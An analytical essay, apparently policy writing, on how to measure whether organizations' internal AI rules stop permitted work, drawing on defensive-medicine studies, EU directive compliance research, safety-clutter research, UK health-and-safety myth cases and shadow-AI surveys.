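Researchers estimate what would have happened without the fear by looking for places where the legal risk changed and little else did. In the 1980s some US states made it harder to win large sums from doctors, for example by capping damages, and others didn't. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, used records of all elderly patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 under Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. Kessler's *The Medical Liability System* reproduces the raw figures for heart attacks, with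 spending measured as hospital spending per patient in the year after the heart attack, in 1991 dollars.

| States | Spending, 1984 | Spending, 1990 | Growth | Died within a year, 1984 | Died within a year, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct reform | $10,194 | $12,618 | 23.8% | 40.2% | 35.7% |
| Direct reform in 1985–87 | $11,304 | $13,186 | 16.6% | 39.5% | 35.3% |

The states with reforms spent more per patient in both years, so comparing states in 1990 alone would suggest that reform makes care more expensive. But spending grew 7.2 percentage points less in the reform states. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences, because it subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. It assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the reform.

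Death rates fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, 4.5 percentage points without reform and 4.2 with it. Kessler and McClellan needed this comparison to call the extra care defensive, because doctors doing less after a reform could also mean that patients were losing useful care. After adjusting for differences between patients and states, they found that the reforms cut spending by 5 to 9 percent without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. Keeping the old liability rules cost more than $500,000 for each extra heart attack patient who survived a year.

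They also ran a check that a reviewer of AI rules could copy. Some states had shortened the time patients have to sue, which shouldn't affect the treatment of elderly heart patients because any injury to them is apparent at once. Spending didn't fall in those states. If it had, the likely cause would have been some other feature of states that pass reforms.

But the result didn't hold up well. Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman re-examined it in a 2017 study, which they summarize in the Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*. With control variables like Kessler and McClellan's, they found a similar fall in spending after the 1980s caps. When they added more controls, the fall shrank to almost nothing.

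They also studied nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. Medicare's hospital spending per person didn't change significantly in those states, but its spending on doctors' services rose by 4 to 5 percent. Because Medicare sets its own prices, the increase came from more services rather than higher prices. If lower legal risk leads to more care, one possible reason is that doctors who had been avoiding risky patients or procedures may have started accepting them. The same team looked for another sign of avoidance in *Damage caps and the labor supply of physicians* (Paik, Black and Hyman, 2016). If fear of lawsuits kept doctors out of a state, caps should have brought some back, but the researchers found no evidence of an increase in the number of doctors treating patients.

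Moghtaderi and colleagues examined types of care separately, using records of about two million patients a year. In the states with new caps, rates of heart stress tests rose, and so did MRI and CT scans in most versions of the analysis, typically by 4 to 6 percent. Invasive heart procedures didn't rise and probably fell by about as much. The team's companion work suggests this happened because doctors replaced some invasive diagnostic procedures with stress tests and became less likely to follow a stress test with something invasive. With less to fear from a lawsuit, they apparently tolerated more uncertainty. A study of total spending would have missed these changes because they partly offset each other. Moghtaderi and colleagues found no evidence that the caps affected deaths.

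Stockley (2019), in *How Do Changes in Medical Malpractice Liability Laws Affect Health Care Spending*, reviewed this literature for the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, and added her own analysis. She judged the effect of caps on Medicare spending uncertain. For people with private insurance, and for some on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, the best estimate was that caps reduced spending by about 1 percent. The difference makes sense because younger patients are much more likely to sue. The office has lowered its estimates of the savings from caps.

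All of these studies depend on states that chose to change their laws, and such states may differ in ways that no control variable captures. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found a cleaner comparison in the US Military Health System. Active-duty patients whom military doctors treat on a base can't sue for malpractice. Their families can, and so can anyone whom the system sends to a civilian hospital. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes how the researchers used records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013:

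1. They compared active-duty patients on base, who couldn't sue, with active-duty patients off base, who could. That gap mixes the effect of immunity with everything else that differs between military and civilian hospitals.
2. They measured the same gap for families and retirees, who could sue in both places, so that only the other differences between the hospitals remained.
3. They subtracted the second gap from the first.
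4. They repeated the exercise using the closure of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

Under both approaches, patients who couldn't sue received about 5 percent less inpatient care. Diagnostic testing was 22 percent lower. The researchers found no evidence of worse outcomes, though they didn't consider that conclusive. In the published version, they call the spending result "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so they may gain less from ordering tests, and soldiers are healthier than most patients. In a later study of births, *Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023), civilian hospitals gave slightly more intensive care than military ones and had notably better outcomes, so the extra care in civilian hospitals isn't necessarily waste.

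More recent work compares places by how often patients make claims instead of by what the law allows. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* shows that states with more malpractice claims between 2008 and 2017 also admitted more emergency patients whose chest pain was unlikely to be serious. Defensive medicine could well explain this. But claims and admissions both fell over the decade, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

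Nine in ten Pennsylvania specialists said they practiced defensively. Studies of behavior put the effect on spending between zero and 9 percent, and the military study, which has the strongest design, puts it at about 5 percent. The survey and the spending estimates can both be right if most doctors act defensively some of the time, usually in small ways, and often by ordering tests they would have ordered anyway.

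### When caution works for the cautious person

Anupam Jena and colleagues (2015) studied whether defensive spending protects doctors from malpractice claims. In their main comparison, as reported in the review *Defensive Medicine*, doctors whose hospital patients cost an average of $39,379 had a 0.3 percent chance of facing a claim in a year, compared with 1.5 percent for doctors whose patients cost an average of $19,725.

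The study is observational, so the extra spending may not be why the high spenders were sued less. They may have been more thorough in ways that prevented injuries, or their patients may have been less inclined to sue. Still, a doctor who orders more tests and is never sued will probably conclude that the tests prevent lawsuits, and might be right even if the tests don't help patients.

An official who has blocked every AI trial for two years will have a clean record and will probably credit the block for it. Because officials don't share equally in a trial's gains and losses, nothing in their experience will contradict that belief. Their satisfaction with a strict rule is therefore weak evidence of how much it harms everyone else. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence if staff have stopped asking to run trials.

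### Counting requests, refusals and delays

Most organizations could start by keeping a log of requests to use or test AI tools. Each entry would record the date, the proposed use, the decision, the clause or reason behind it, the date of the answer and what happened afterwards. The log should include withdrawn requests and partial refusals, such as when someone asks for a three-month trial and is allowed two weeks with no real data.

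Each simple count can mislead, and the refusal rate is the worst. Suppose staff submit 50 requests in the first year of a rule and officials refuse 25. In the second year staff submit 20 and officials refuse four. The number of approved trials has dropped from 25 to 16, yet the refusal rate has improved from 50 to 20 percent. Staff may have learned which requests are likely to be refused and stopped submitting them. The number of approved trials, or the number of requests per hundred staff, is a better measure.

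The office understates waiting times if it counts only the requests it has answered. Suppose it received 40 requests, answered 18 of them in an average of 12 days, and has left the other 22 waiting for more than 60 days. It can truthfully report an average response time of 12 days, although more than half of the requests have waited over 60 days. The median waiting time should include the unanswered requests.

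Only refusals in which the internal rule stopped permitted work belong in the total. If the mandate itself rules out a use, refusing it stops no legitimate work. A refused trial that runs four months later with a safer tool was delayed, not lost, and a trial that a team dropped because a vendor sold something better wasn't stopped by the rule.

Even a perfect log can't show what would have happened without the rule. To estimate that, a reviewer needs to compare units that work under different rules, and the medical studies offer several designs. The simplest is to compare the change in a bureau that tightened its rule with the change in a similar bureau that didn't. Comparing levels is riskier, because a bureau may have strict rules because its work is sensitive. If a bureau's rule covers only projects with personal data, its other projects can serve as a comparison group that shows what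 else was changing, as military families did for Frakes and Gruber. A reorganization that moves a team from one bureau's rules to another's can be used the way base closures were in that study.

Following Kessler and McClellan, an evaluator can also check the number of requests for ordinary software, which a rule about AI shouldn't change. If those requests fell by as much as the AI requests did, a budget cut or a hiring freeze is a more likely cause than the rule. It also helps to count different kinds of work separately, as Moghtaderi and colleagues did with tests and procedures, because staff might replace trials on real case files with trials on made-up ones. The total would then stay the same while the agency learned less from each trial.

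Comparing different kinds of work could also test OPM's complaint that agencies are overcautious. If misreading the rules had been holding back AI projects in hiring, new hiring projects should increase more after OPM's August 2026 memo than new projects in benefits or inspections, which the memo didn't address. But part of any increase would come from OPM's encouragement to use AI.

### Work that nobody proposed

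In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) make the most direct attempt so far to study AI systems that organizations gave up on. Non-development, in their terms, means deciding not to build a proposed system, and abandonment means deciding to stop building or using one. They listed possible reasons from the literature in six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from people affected, technical difficulties, organizational politics, lack of resources, and legal or regulatory concerns. They then looked for real cases in two places.

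One source was a public database of AI incidents and controversies. In October 2025 it had 2,109 entries, 91 of which involved an abandoned system. Legal or regulatory concerns contributed to 38 of these cases according to the paper's text and 37 according to its summary table. The other source was an online survey of people who build, commission or oversee AI systems. The 28 usable responses covered 12 abandoned projects, and legal concerns played a part in only one or two of those, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses.

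The database's 42 percent figure could be used to support the claim that regulation kills AI projects, and the survey could be used to support the opposite, but the two cover different kinds of cases. The database mostly covers public scandals. Organizations abandoned 85 percent of its systems after deployment, often once the press or advocacy groups had noticed them, and by then lawyers are usually involved. In the survey, many projects ended early because of missing data, weak sponsorship, poor results or the discovery that buying a tool was easier. Only one respondent, whose project was a tool to support software engineers, blamed a lack of regulatory guidance. That respondent also ticked a dozen reasons outside the legal category, including changing priorities and a timeline that was too long.

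This is useful evidence against assuming that a rule ended every project abandoned after it appeared, but it can't show how much work AI rules stop. Twelve projects from people who answered calls on LinkedIn, Slack and mailing lists are not enough to estimate a rate, and the researchers found that respondents were more willing to talk about projects that continued. The survey covered only people who build systems, so it left out people like a caseworker who wanted to try a chatbot on a form letter. The legal category doesn't separate correct readings of the law from overcautious ones. The researchers' definition of non-development also excludes projects that nobody proposed.

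Chappidi and Singh's survey method is worth borrowing. They asked about each group of reasons separately, let people tick as many as applied, and shuffled the order of the groups. An agency will get a lower and more believable figure if it asks "Why did you drop it?", with the policy as one of thirty possible answers, than if it asks "Did the AI policy stop you?", which invites a yes.

Few respondents reported any formal process for deciding whether to build. Without a process there are no refusals to count, so the reviewer has to look for missing proposals in other ways. The reviewer can ask staff, before mentioning any rule, which tasks they had wanted to try AI on in the past three months and what became of each idea. The reviewer can also give them short descriptions of ten trials that the mandate and the internal rule both permit, and ask which they would be allowed to run. If most think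 that six of the ten are forbidden, they are working under a stricter rule than the written one, though this doesn't prove they wanted to run any of those trials.

It also helps to ask whether people had a request refused themselves or only heard about someone else's. In *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, a survey of 211 doctors, 7.6 percent had faced a lawsuit and 38.9 percent knew a colleague who had. News of one refusal can spread just as widely, and many of those who hear it won't know the details that made the case unusual.

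Loosening a rule shows most clearly how much work it was stopping. If a bureau cuts its required signatures from three to one and proposals double within a few months, the old requirement had probably held back some of the new ones. The first months will exaggerate the effect, because a backlog clears only once and publicity about the change will bring in some people who had never thought of asking.

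### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Bureau A has 400 staff. In January it begins to require a compliance officer's approval for every AI trial, although the mandate requires approval only for high-impact uses. Bureau B does similar work and keeps its old rules. At the end of the year, all 400 staff at Bureau A answer a survey, and 240 say the rule made them drop at least one idea for using AI. A manager tells the director that the rule has stopped 60 percent of the bureau's experimentation.

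The log of trials gives a different answer.

| Trials started | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau A (new rule) | 80 | 60 | −25% |
| Bureau B (old rules) | 100 | 90 | −10% |

A before-and-after comparison suggests that the rule stopped 20 trials in Bureau A, or 25 percent. But trials also fell by 10 percent in Bureau B, where the rules had not changed, perhaps because budgets were tight. With the same 10 percent decline, Bureau A would have started 72 trials. It started 60, so the estimated loss is 12 trials, or about 17 percent.

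The manager's 60 percent is a share of people, and the 17 percent is a share of trials. To connect them, the reviewer interviews 40 of the 240 people at random and asks what each dropped idea had needed. Most of the ideas had been passing thoughts, or had also lacked data or time. Six people, or 15 percent, had a real plan with data, colleagues and a start date. At that rate, 36 of the 240 had real plans, which makes 12 trials at three people each. Real numbers wouldn't agree so neatly, but the gap would still arise mostly because the survey counted every idea, and most ideas never become trials under any rule.

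The estimate of 12 is also uncertain because the counts are small. The rule's effect as a ratio is (60/80) ÷ (90/100), or 0.83. If trials start independently of one another, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly the square root of 1/60 + 1/80 + 1/90 + 1/100, which is 0.22. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from 0.54 to 1.29, or from a loss of 46 percent to a gain of 29 percent. The data are therefore consistent with a rule that stopped nothing, but not with one that stopped 60 percent of trials. Each of the four counts would have to be around 460 to distinguish a loss of 17 percent from chance, and few agencies run that many trials. Pooling several bureaus or years would help, as would counting something more frequent, such as requests.

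Bureau B may not be a fair comparison either, because its staff might have heard about Bureau A's new rule and become more careful. If they would otherwise have started 100 trials again, Bureau A's loss would be 20 trials, not 12. To check, the reviewer could ask Bureau B's staff whether they knew about the rule.

Only some of the 12 trials count as lost legitimate work. Suppose that three involved uses for which the mandate itself required safeguards the teams hadn't planned, and that four others started the following spring after a long wait. That leaves five permitted trials that never happened and four that ran late. Five is far below the manager's 60 percent, but if one of them would have shown the bureau that its claims software was making mistakes, it may have mattered more than the other four lost trials combined.

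## Whether more internal rules make an organization safer

An internal rule that stops several permitted trials may still be worth keeping if it prevents a serious incident. Researchers can't easily find out whether added rules prevent incidents, so most have measured something easier, such as whether people follow the rules or think them useful. The clearest figures come from EU law and suggest that adding rules makes a mandate harder to carry out, while making its requirements stricter can help.

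### What happens after countries change a directive

Zhelyazkova and Thomann (2021), in *'I did it my way'*, studied how 27 EU member states (all except Croatia) applied 17 directives in practice between 2007 and 2013. Ten of the directives dealt with justice and home affairs (such as asylum and immigration), four with social policy (including discrimination at work), and three with the environment. They scored each country's version of the rules for density and restrictiveness, as in their 2017 study, and then looked at whether the country had trouble applying the law.

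Both kinds of information came from reports that outside experts wrote for the European Commission. The researchers rated a country's practical compliance with a directive as full if the experts found no practical problems, limited if they found one major problem, and low if they found several major ones. This gave 277 observations, each pairing a country with a directive. The statistical model controlled for other influences, including the quality of the country's public administration, its government's attitude to the EU and the complexity of the directive.

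The table shows the model's predicted probabilities. Zhelyazkova and Thomann report the first and last columns, and the middle column is the remainder.

| National version of the directive | No practical problem | One major problem | Several major problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules fewer, on average | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| Two rules more, on average | 29% | 22% | 49% |
| Laxer than the directive | 23% | 24% | 53% |
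| Stricter than the directive | 74% | 19% | 7% |

Countries that added rules were much more likely to have several problems, but their chance of having exactly one stayed at about a fifth. One more rule on average multiplied the odds of having several problems rather than none by about 2.7, while one step up in strictness cut those odds by nearly two thirds. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 6 for the effect of an extra rule.

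Zhelyazkova and Thomann suggest several reasons why extra rules cause trouble. Officials have more rules to carry out and more chances to make mistakes. Enforcers with limited resources have to choose which rules to monitor. Officials may also be unsure whether to follow the EU text or the national one. For instance, when Poland and Spain carried out a directive on companies that transport illegal immigrants, they added three kinds of financial penalty, and it was unclear when each one applied.

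Stricter requirements may help because they tell people what to do. France went beyond the gender equality directive by specifying employers' and employees' obligations to negotiate over the pay gap. Several other countries loosened two anti-discrimination directives by allowing unequal treatment in certain occupations, such as the army or the church. The directives permitted this, but the national laws left unclear which features of a job justified an exception. The researchers also tested the opposite idea, that strict rules fail because they leave officials no room to adapt, and found no evidence for it.

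These results are about compliance, and a country can comply fully with a rule that does little good. Latvia left out a condition that limited an air pollution directive to pollutants with harmful effects above a critical level. Its authorities could then forbid all air pollutants in sensitive areas and no longer had to keep measuring emissions. This made the law easier to apply, but it doesn't show that the law protected anyone better. An AI ban is also easier to apply than a rule that requires judgment, because it's easy to see whether staff are obeying it.

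The design has other weaknesses. Countries may add rules because they expect a directive to be hard to apply, in which case the difficulty causes the extra rules. The same expert reports supplied the data on both the additions and the problems, so a thorough expert would tend to find more of each. The researchers controlled for report length, and longer reports did contain more problems. Only seven of the directives fell outside justice and home affairs. The ends of the restrictiveness scale are also unclear, since the paper describes scores of −1, 0 or 1 for each provision but averages that run from −2 to 2.

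Two side findings matter for AI rules. Countries that transposed a directive correctly were much less likely to have several practical problems, so getting the required parts right matters at least as much as avoiding extras. Compliance was also worse when more ministers took part in adopting the national law, which fits the earlier argument about layers of approval.

Adding rules can make them harder to follow, while making a rule stricter can make it easier to follow, which is another reason to score number and strictness separately. Suppose one agency forbids staff to put patient records into any chatbot outside an approved list, and another requires a privacy form, an ethics form and a security form that define "sensitive data" in three different ways. The first agency's rule is stricter, but staff will probably find it easier to follow. A strict rule can also be unclear, though. The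 instruction that programs submitting health data could not use "algorithms" was extremely strict, and nobody could have worked out what it covered.

### Safety clutter

Workplace safety researchers call added rules that don't help "safety clutter". Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues defined it in 2018 as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the actual work safer. In WorkSafe Queensland's *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, Provan urged managers to doubt their assumptions about what keeps workers safe and to go and see how people really work.

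*Safety clutter*, a 2026 study of American construction by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, reports that Rae's team identified three ways clutter arises. Duplication means doing several things that serve the same purpose. Generalization means applying a rule where it doesn't belong, as when office staff have to follow procedures for high-risk field work. Over-specification means turning a simple precaution into a long, detailed procedure. Treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact would be an example of generalization.

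Rae is too quick to condemn duplication. In the podcast episode *What is safety clutter?*, he argues that if two activities perform the same function, at least one must be unnecessary. But suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of the dangerous flaws in AI tools. If they work independently, only 4 percent of the flaws will get past both. If the second reviewer just confirms that the first has signed, 20 percent will still get through. The second review is clutter only when it is just a confirmation, but the paperwork may look identical either way.

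Clutter persists because adding a safety task is easier than removing one. Accidents and outside pressure prompt new tasks, while organizations rarely have an occasion to look for tasks to drop. Raheemy and colleagues also cite research that traces clutter partly to defensive documentation and misreadings of regulators' intentions. Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?* describes construction organizations as reluctant to cut back even though they worry that their systems are bloated.

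A simple mandate can still lead organizations to write too many internal rules. Norwegian regulations require fish farms and ships to have safety management systems but mostly leave the details to the companies. *How deregulation can become overregulation* (Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 35 employees of salmon-farming companies and ten ship navigators, who described a rapidly growing number of internal rules that fitted the work badly. The researchers blame the need to make work auditable, managers' insecurity about liability, and the way auditors work. Much the same could happen with OMB's M-25-21, which also tells agencies to set up procedures and leaves them to work out many of the details.

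It is less clear that clutter causes accidents. Størkersen and colleagues used only what the interviewees said about overregulation, so their paper can't show how often the extra rules helped. They also mention that accidents increased after regulators began to require safety management, but the increase could have many causes, including better reporting. Raheemy and colleagues held three day-long discussions with 29 experienced construction professionals and spent about 200 hours shadowing crews on 11 sites. They sorted clutter into 11 types but acknowledge that researchers need more evidence to show that it causes serious injuries. They argue that clutter takes up time supervisors could spend on the most dangerous work.

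Workers' opinions are also an uncertain guide to which rules improve safety. PSNet's *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (2023) summarizes a survey in which British and Australian healthcare staff often named paperwork, duplication and "intentional rounding" (checking on patients at set times) as low-value practices. But a nurse who finds nothing wrong on hundreds of rounds may still catch a serious problem on the next one.

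An Australian project went further and removed some of the clutter at Logan Water, a water utility. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports that Griffith University researchers found that the utility's safety documents had little to do with keeping crews safe, and that removing clutter raised productivity. The crews did highly repetitive, routine work and already had safe habits, which a team trying an AI tool for the first time does not have.

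### Fixed limits or guides for skilled judgment

People who disagree about whether a rule is clutter often disagree about what rules are for. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research on workplace safety rules since 1986 and describes two opposing views. In one, rules are fixed limits that management imposes on workers, and breaking them is bad behavior that should be suppressed. In the other, rules develop locally and keep changing, and much of a worker's skill lies in adapting them to different situations. Hale and Borys try to combine the two views by centering rule management on monitoring how people use rules and adapting the rules accordingly.

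Hale and Borys, with Adams, applied these ideas to government regulation in *Safety regulation*, which distinguishes three kinds of rule. The AI examples here are invented.

| Kind of rule | Workplace example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A factory may release at most 200 tons of mercury a year | No one loses a benefit because of a software error |
| Process | Assess the risks before starting any new task | Test a tool on old cases before using it on new ones |
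| Action | Everyone on the building site wears an approved hard hat | Never paste patient records into a public chatbot |

Action rules are easy to check and require less expertise. They also suit emergencies, when there is no time to deliberate, and situations where people need to predict one another's behavior, such as when choosing which side of the road to drive on. But covering a subject takes many of them, and each has exceptions its author may not have foreseen, so following one can be dangerous in an unusual case. Large companies with complicated technology tend to prefer goals and process rules, which they have the expertise to interpret, while small businesses usually ask for simple instructions.

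Hale and colleagues worry most about distant regulators imposing many action rules. Managers then ask which regulations apply to them instead of what is dangerous in their own work. They tend to obey the letter of the rules, and small firms often wait for an inspector to tell them what to do. A bureau whose department tells it "no generative AI" is in a similar position. It has little reason to learn which uses would be risky, and may be badly prepared if the ban ends.

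Hale and colleagues wrote the argument for an American debate about reducing regulation, on commission from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. They present many of its principles as postulates and say that few studies compare good and bad regulation. One study they cite found that flexible environmental rules were better for productivity at electric utilities, but this doesn't show that the rules were safer.

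Hale and colleagues' view seems to conflict with the EU finding that stricter, more specific requirements work better. But they accept that someone has to turn a goal into specific actions, and their question is who should. In the EU study, national governments supplied the detail, and they were closer to the people applying it than the EU legislators were. An agency that turns OMB's general requirements into a few clear instructions for its own staff may help in the same way, as long as it can change those instructions when they turn out to be wrong.

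### Bans blamed on safety law

Organizations in the UK have blamed health and safety rules for bans the rules didn't require. In April 2012 the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set up the Myth Busters Challenge Panel, which invited the public to report such decisions, examined the facts of each case and published a ruling. By August 2013 the panel had reviewed more than 200 cases and found that almost none of the restrictions had any basis in health and safety law, according to SHP's *Myth Busters panel roots out safety ‘jobsworths’*.

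Researchers at the University of Exeter later analyzed all 272 cases from the panel's first two years. Many of them involved shops and leisure businesses, according to the university's *Study uncovers the reason behind health and safety myths*. One leisure center refused to lend swimmers floats or goggles. IPESearch lists a fishmonger who wouldn't fillet a fish, a charity shop that wouldn't sell knitting needles and a school that banned yo-yos.

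The panel's cases had several causes. Judith Hackitt, who chaired both HSE and the panel, traced most of the perverse decisions reported in the media to fear of being sued, according to HRreview's *Myth Busters panel already handled over 50 cases*. The University of Exeter report emphasizes weaknesses in organizations' capacity, which lead them to use health and safety questionably. Some organizations wanted an excuse. In the panel's 300th case, a village pub blamed health and safety for the lack of a mirror in its disabled toilet, but the panel concluded that the real reason was to save money. In a statement quoted in *Mythbusters Challenge Panel (MBCP) Case Analysis*, Hackitt asked organizations to "Give the real reason for the decision you take." Similarly, an official who blocks a chatbot because the license costs too much could give that as the reason.

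The panel found restrictions unfounded far more often than the Dutch inquiry into gold-plating did, which upheld at most 24 percent of complaints. One likely reason is that the Dutch complaints were about national laws, which often had real EU requirements behind them, while the panel dealt with spur-of-the-moment decisions by shops and schools. HSE, which was ruling on the bans, also had some reason to disown them because they had damaged its reputation. The panel's 272 cases, about 11 a month, came from complaints, as the Dutch figures did, so they don't show how common such bans were.

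The panel also didn't measure safety. A ban with no legal basis could still prevent an injury, though refusing a float to a weak swimmer probably wouldn't. Tom Jones, head of policy at Thompsons Solicitors, a law firm that acts for trade unions, objected in *Health and safety myths wrong priority for HSE* that the Exeter research was not about workplace safety. He pointed out that 133 people were killed at work in 2013/14 and 78,000 were injured. His figures don't show that the panel's rulings were wrong, but they are a good reason not to remove real safeguards along with the silly ones.

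### What compliance work achieves

Compliance work can also help people trying to make AI safer. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of how companies handle fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies gave this work less priority than other AI development. Staff described small teams, short deadlines and resistance from managers when a test might delay a launch.

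Several studies found that those staff could win money and support by pointing to the legal risk created by regulation, especially in companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments. Even laws that were not yet in force could have this effect, since companies that expected scrutiny wrote policies and created specialist jobs. In four surveys that compared concerns, practitioners ranked privacy highest, which Deng and colleagues connect to existing privacy laws.

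Some staff rely on legal risk to justify their budget, so an internal rule that looks excessive may be the reason a testing team gets funded. These staff also have an incentive to exaggerate what the law requires, which might fund a useful test in one company and stop a harmless trial in another. Deng and colleagues don't examine how often staff overstate the law.

More attention to fairness doesn't always improve practice. In fields such as finance, human resources and healthcare, where discrimination and privacy laws already applied, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided the support or expertise to do it well. Practitioners in many studies worried that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. Deng and colleagues compare this with Edelman's account of how employers responded to civil rights law.

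Most of the studies in the review relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. Interviews can show that staff got a bigger budget, but not that fewer people were harmed as a result. The review excluded studies that covered only public-sector developers, so it is weaker evidence about government agencies than about companies. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues say it's unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI.

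### What carries over to AI

The finding that regulation helps safety staff get resources comes from AI companies. The findings about clutter and the number of rules come from other fields, but they probably apply to AI too because they concern how people handle rules. A program manager with three conflicting AI policies has the same problem as a Polish official with three penalties to choose from. An official who wants to remove an AI checklist faces the same obstacles as one who wants to remove a construction checklist. AI changes quickly, so an AI checklist that nobody removes will probably go out of date sooner than a construction one.

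Judgments about which safeguards are useless carry over to AI much less well. Construction has a long record of accidents, and Raheemy and colleagues cite research tracing most serious injuries and deaths to work plans that are missing or ignored and controls that are missing or insufficient. A safety manager can ask whether a form addresses either problem. Deng and colleagues note that AI developers lack the structured incident reviews of safety-critical industries. The public AI incident database that Chappidi and Singh used doesn't count uses that went well, so nobody can use it to calculate how often a given kind of tool causes harm.

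In the earlier example of a three-month trial, an extra review cost the agency 30 units and an incident did 1,000 units of harm, so the review is worthwhile if it prevents an incident in more than 3 percent of trials. Suppose the reviewers have looked at 50 trials and found nothing. A review that would prevent incidents in 3 percent of trials has a 22 percent chance of finding nothing in 50, so it's too early to conclude that the review isn't worthwhile. After 100 trials with no findings, that chance falls to about 5 percent. If an incident would do 100,000 units of harm, the review breaks even when it prevents three incidents in 10,000 trials, and the agency would need about 10,000 trials with no findings to reach the same confidence. Few agencies will ever run that many, and the tools will have changed long before then.

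Agencies can partly make up for the missing record by testing the safeguard. An agency could add ten proposals with known faults, such as a tool that sends personal data to an outside server, to the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch none, the review is probably clutter. If they catch eight, the review can at least detect the kinds of faults the agency thought to plant, though the agency still won't know how often such faults occur in real proposals.

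## Where the risk goes when a tool or trial is forbidden

If a bureau forbids its staff to use a chatbot to summarize letters from the public, someone still has to deal with the letters. A clerk may paste them into a free chatbot on a phone, or the bureau may hire a firm whose staff use the same chatbot. The clerk may go back to skimming and miss a letter that reports a danger. Or the letters may pile up while the people who wrote them wait. Each of these outcomes displaces the risk, and probably none of them will appear in the bureau's incident log.

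### The survey behind the 71 percent

Most of the evidence on displacement concerns staff who turn to unapproved tools. On 7 September 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, warned employers about this practice, known as shadow AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the agency expects it to persist because staff take up new services faster than organizations can assess them and offer alternatives. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* adds that the agency partly blames unclear or overly restrictive policies. The NCSC cited Microsoft research in which 71 percent of UK employees had used AI tools their employer hadn't approved.

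In October 2025, the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 2,003 employees for Microsoft, including at least 500 in large businesses and at least 500 in public sector organizations. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71 percent "have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work" and that 51 percent still do so every week. The announcement doesn't include the survey question. Workplace Insight's *Most people now use unapproved AI tools despite security and privacy risks* gives the wording as "used or tried", which would include someone who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells the kind of workplace AI that its announcement recommends.

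The employees' reasons for using the tools have little to do with bans. Forty-one percent said they were used to them from their personal life, and 28 percent said their company offered no approved option. If an employer has no written AI policy, its staff may be using unapproved tools without breaking any rule.

Even a perfectly worded survey of who has ever used an unapproved tool couldn't show how much use a ban had displaced. If 71 people in each of two 100-person offices had used one at some point, the survey would give the same result for both, however often those people used them.

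| | Office A (no rule) | Office B (ban since January) |
|---|---|---|
| Have ever used an unapproved tool | 71 | 71 |
| Used one every week last year | 50 | 50 |
| Use one every week now | 50 | 10 |

Office B's ban stopped 40 people's weekly use of the tools, but 10 people kept using them in secret. A survey of lifetime use alone would show 71 percent in both offices, even if everyone in Office B obeyed the ban. Measuring displacement, like measuring stopped work, requires a before-and-after comparison with a similar office. The risk also depends on what the remaining ten people do with the tools, since one of them could be pasting in personnel files.

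Other surveys measure different things, so their results vary widely. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that 59 percent of more than 1,000 US employees used unapproved tools. Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, gives 27 percent for government professionals. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a global study of 48,000 people in which 44 percent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. The highest figure, more than 90 percent, comes from an MIT report that Fortune (2025) covered, but it is the share of companies where workers use personal chatbot accounts, so a company with only a few such workers could count.

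A few surveys do cover prohibited use. In a survey for the software company PagerDuty, 66 percent of office professionals had used AI for work although they thought it wasn't permitted, according to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*. Some of them may have been wrong about the policy, and this figure too includes anyone who had ever done it. In Tech.co's *Study*, 28 percent of employees who use AI said they would go on using it if their employer prohibited it, which is a guess about future behavior. Workplace Insight's *People are simply ignoring bans on AI use at work* relies on a poll in which 54 percent of employed adults used AI at work and 25 percent of businesses banned or significantly limited it. Those figures don't show that anyone ignored a ban, because the AI users could all work for the other businesses.

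### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the sudden ban to study more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used difference-in-differences to compare how activity changed in Italy between the four working days before the ban and the four after it with how it changed over the same days in Austria, France and Spain.

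Overall, the ban had no significant effect on how much Italian developers produced, though they closed fewer bug reports and requests. Without ChatGPT, less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that these developers had struggled to spot the chatbot's mistakes, but they can't rule out that it had distracted them.

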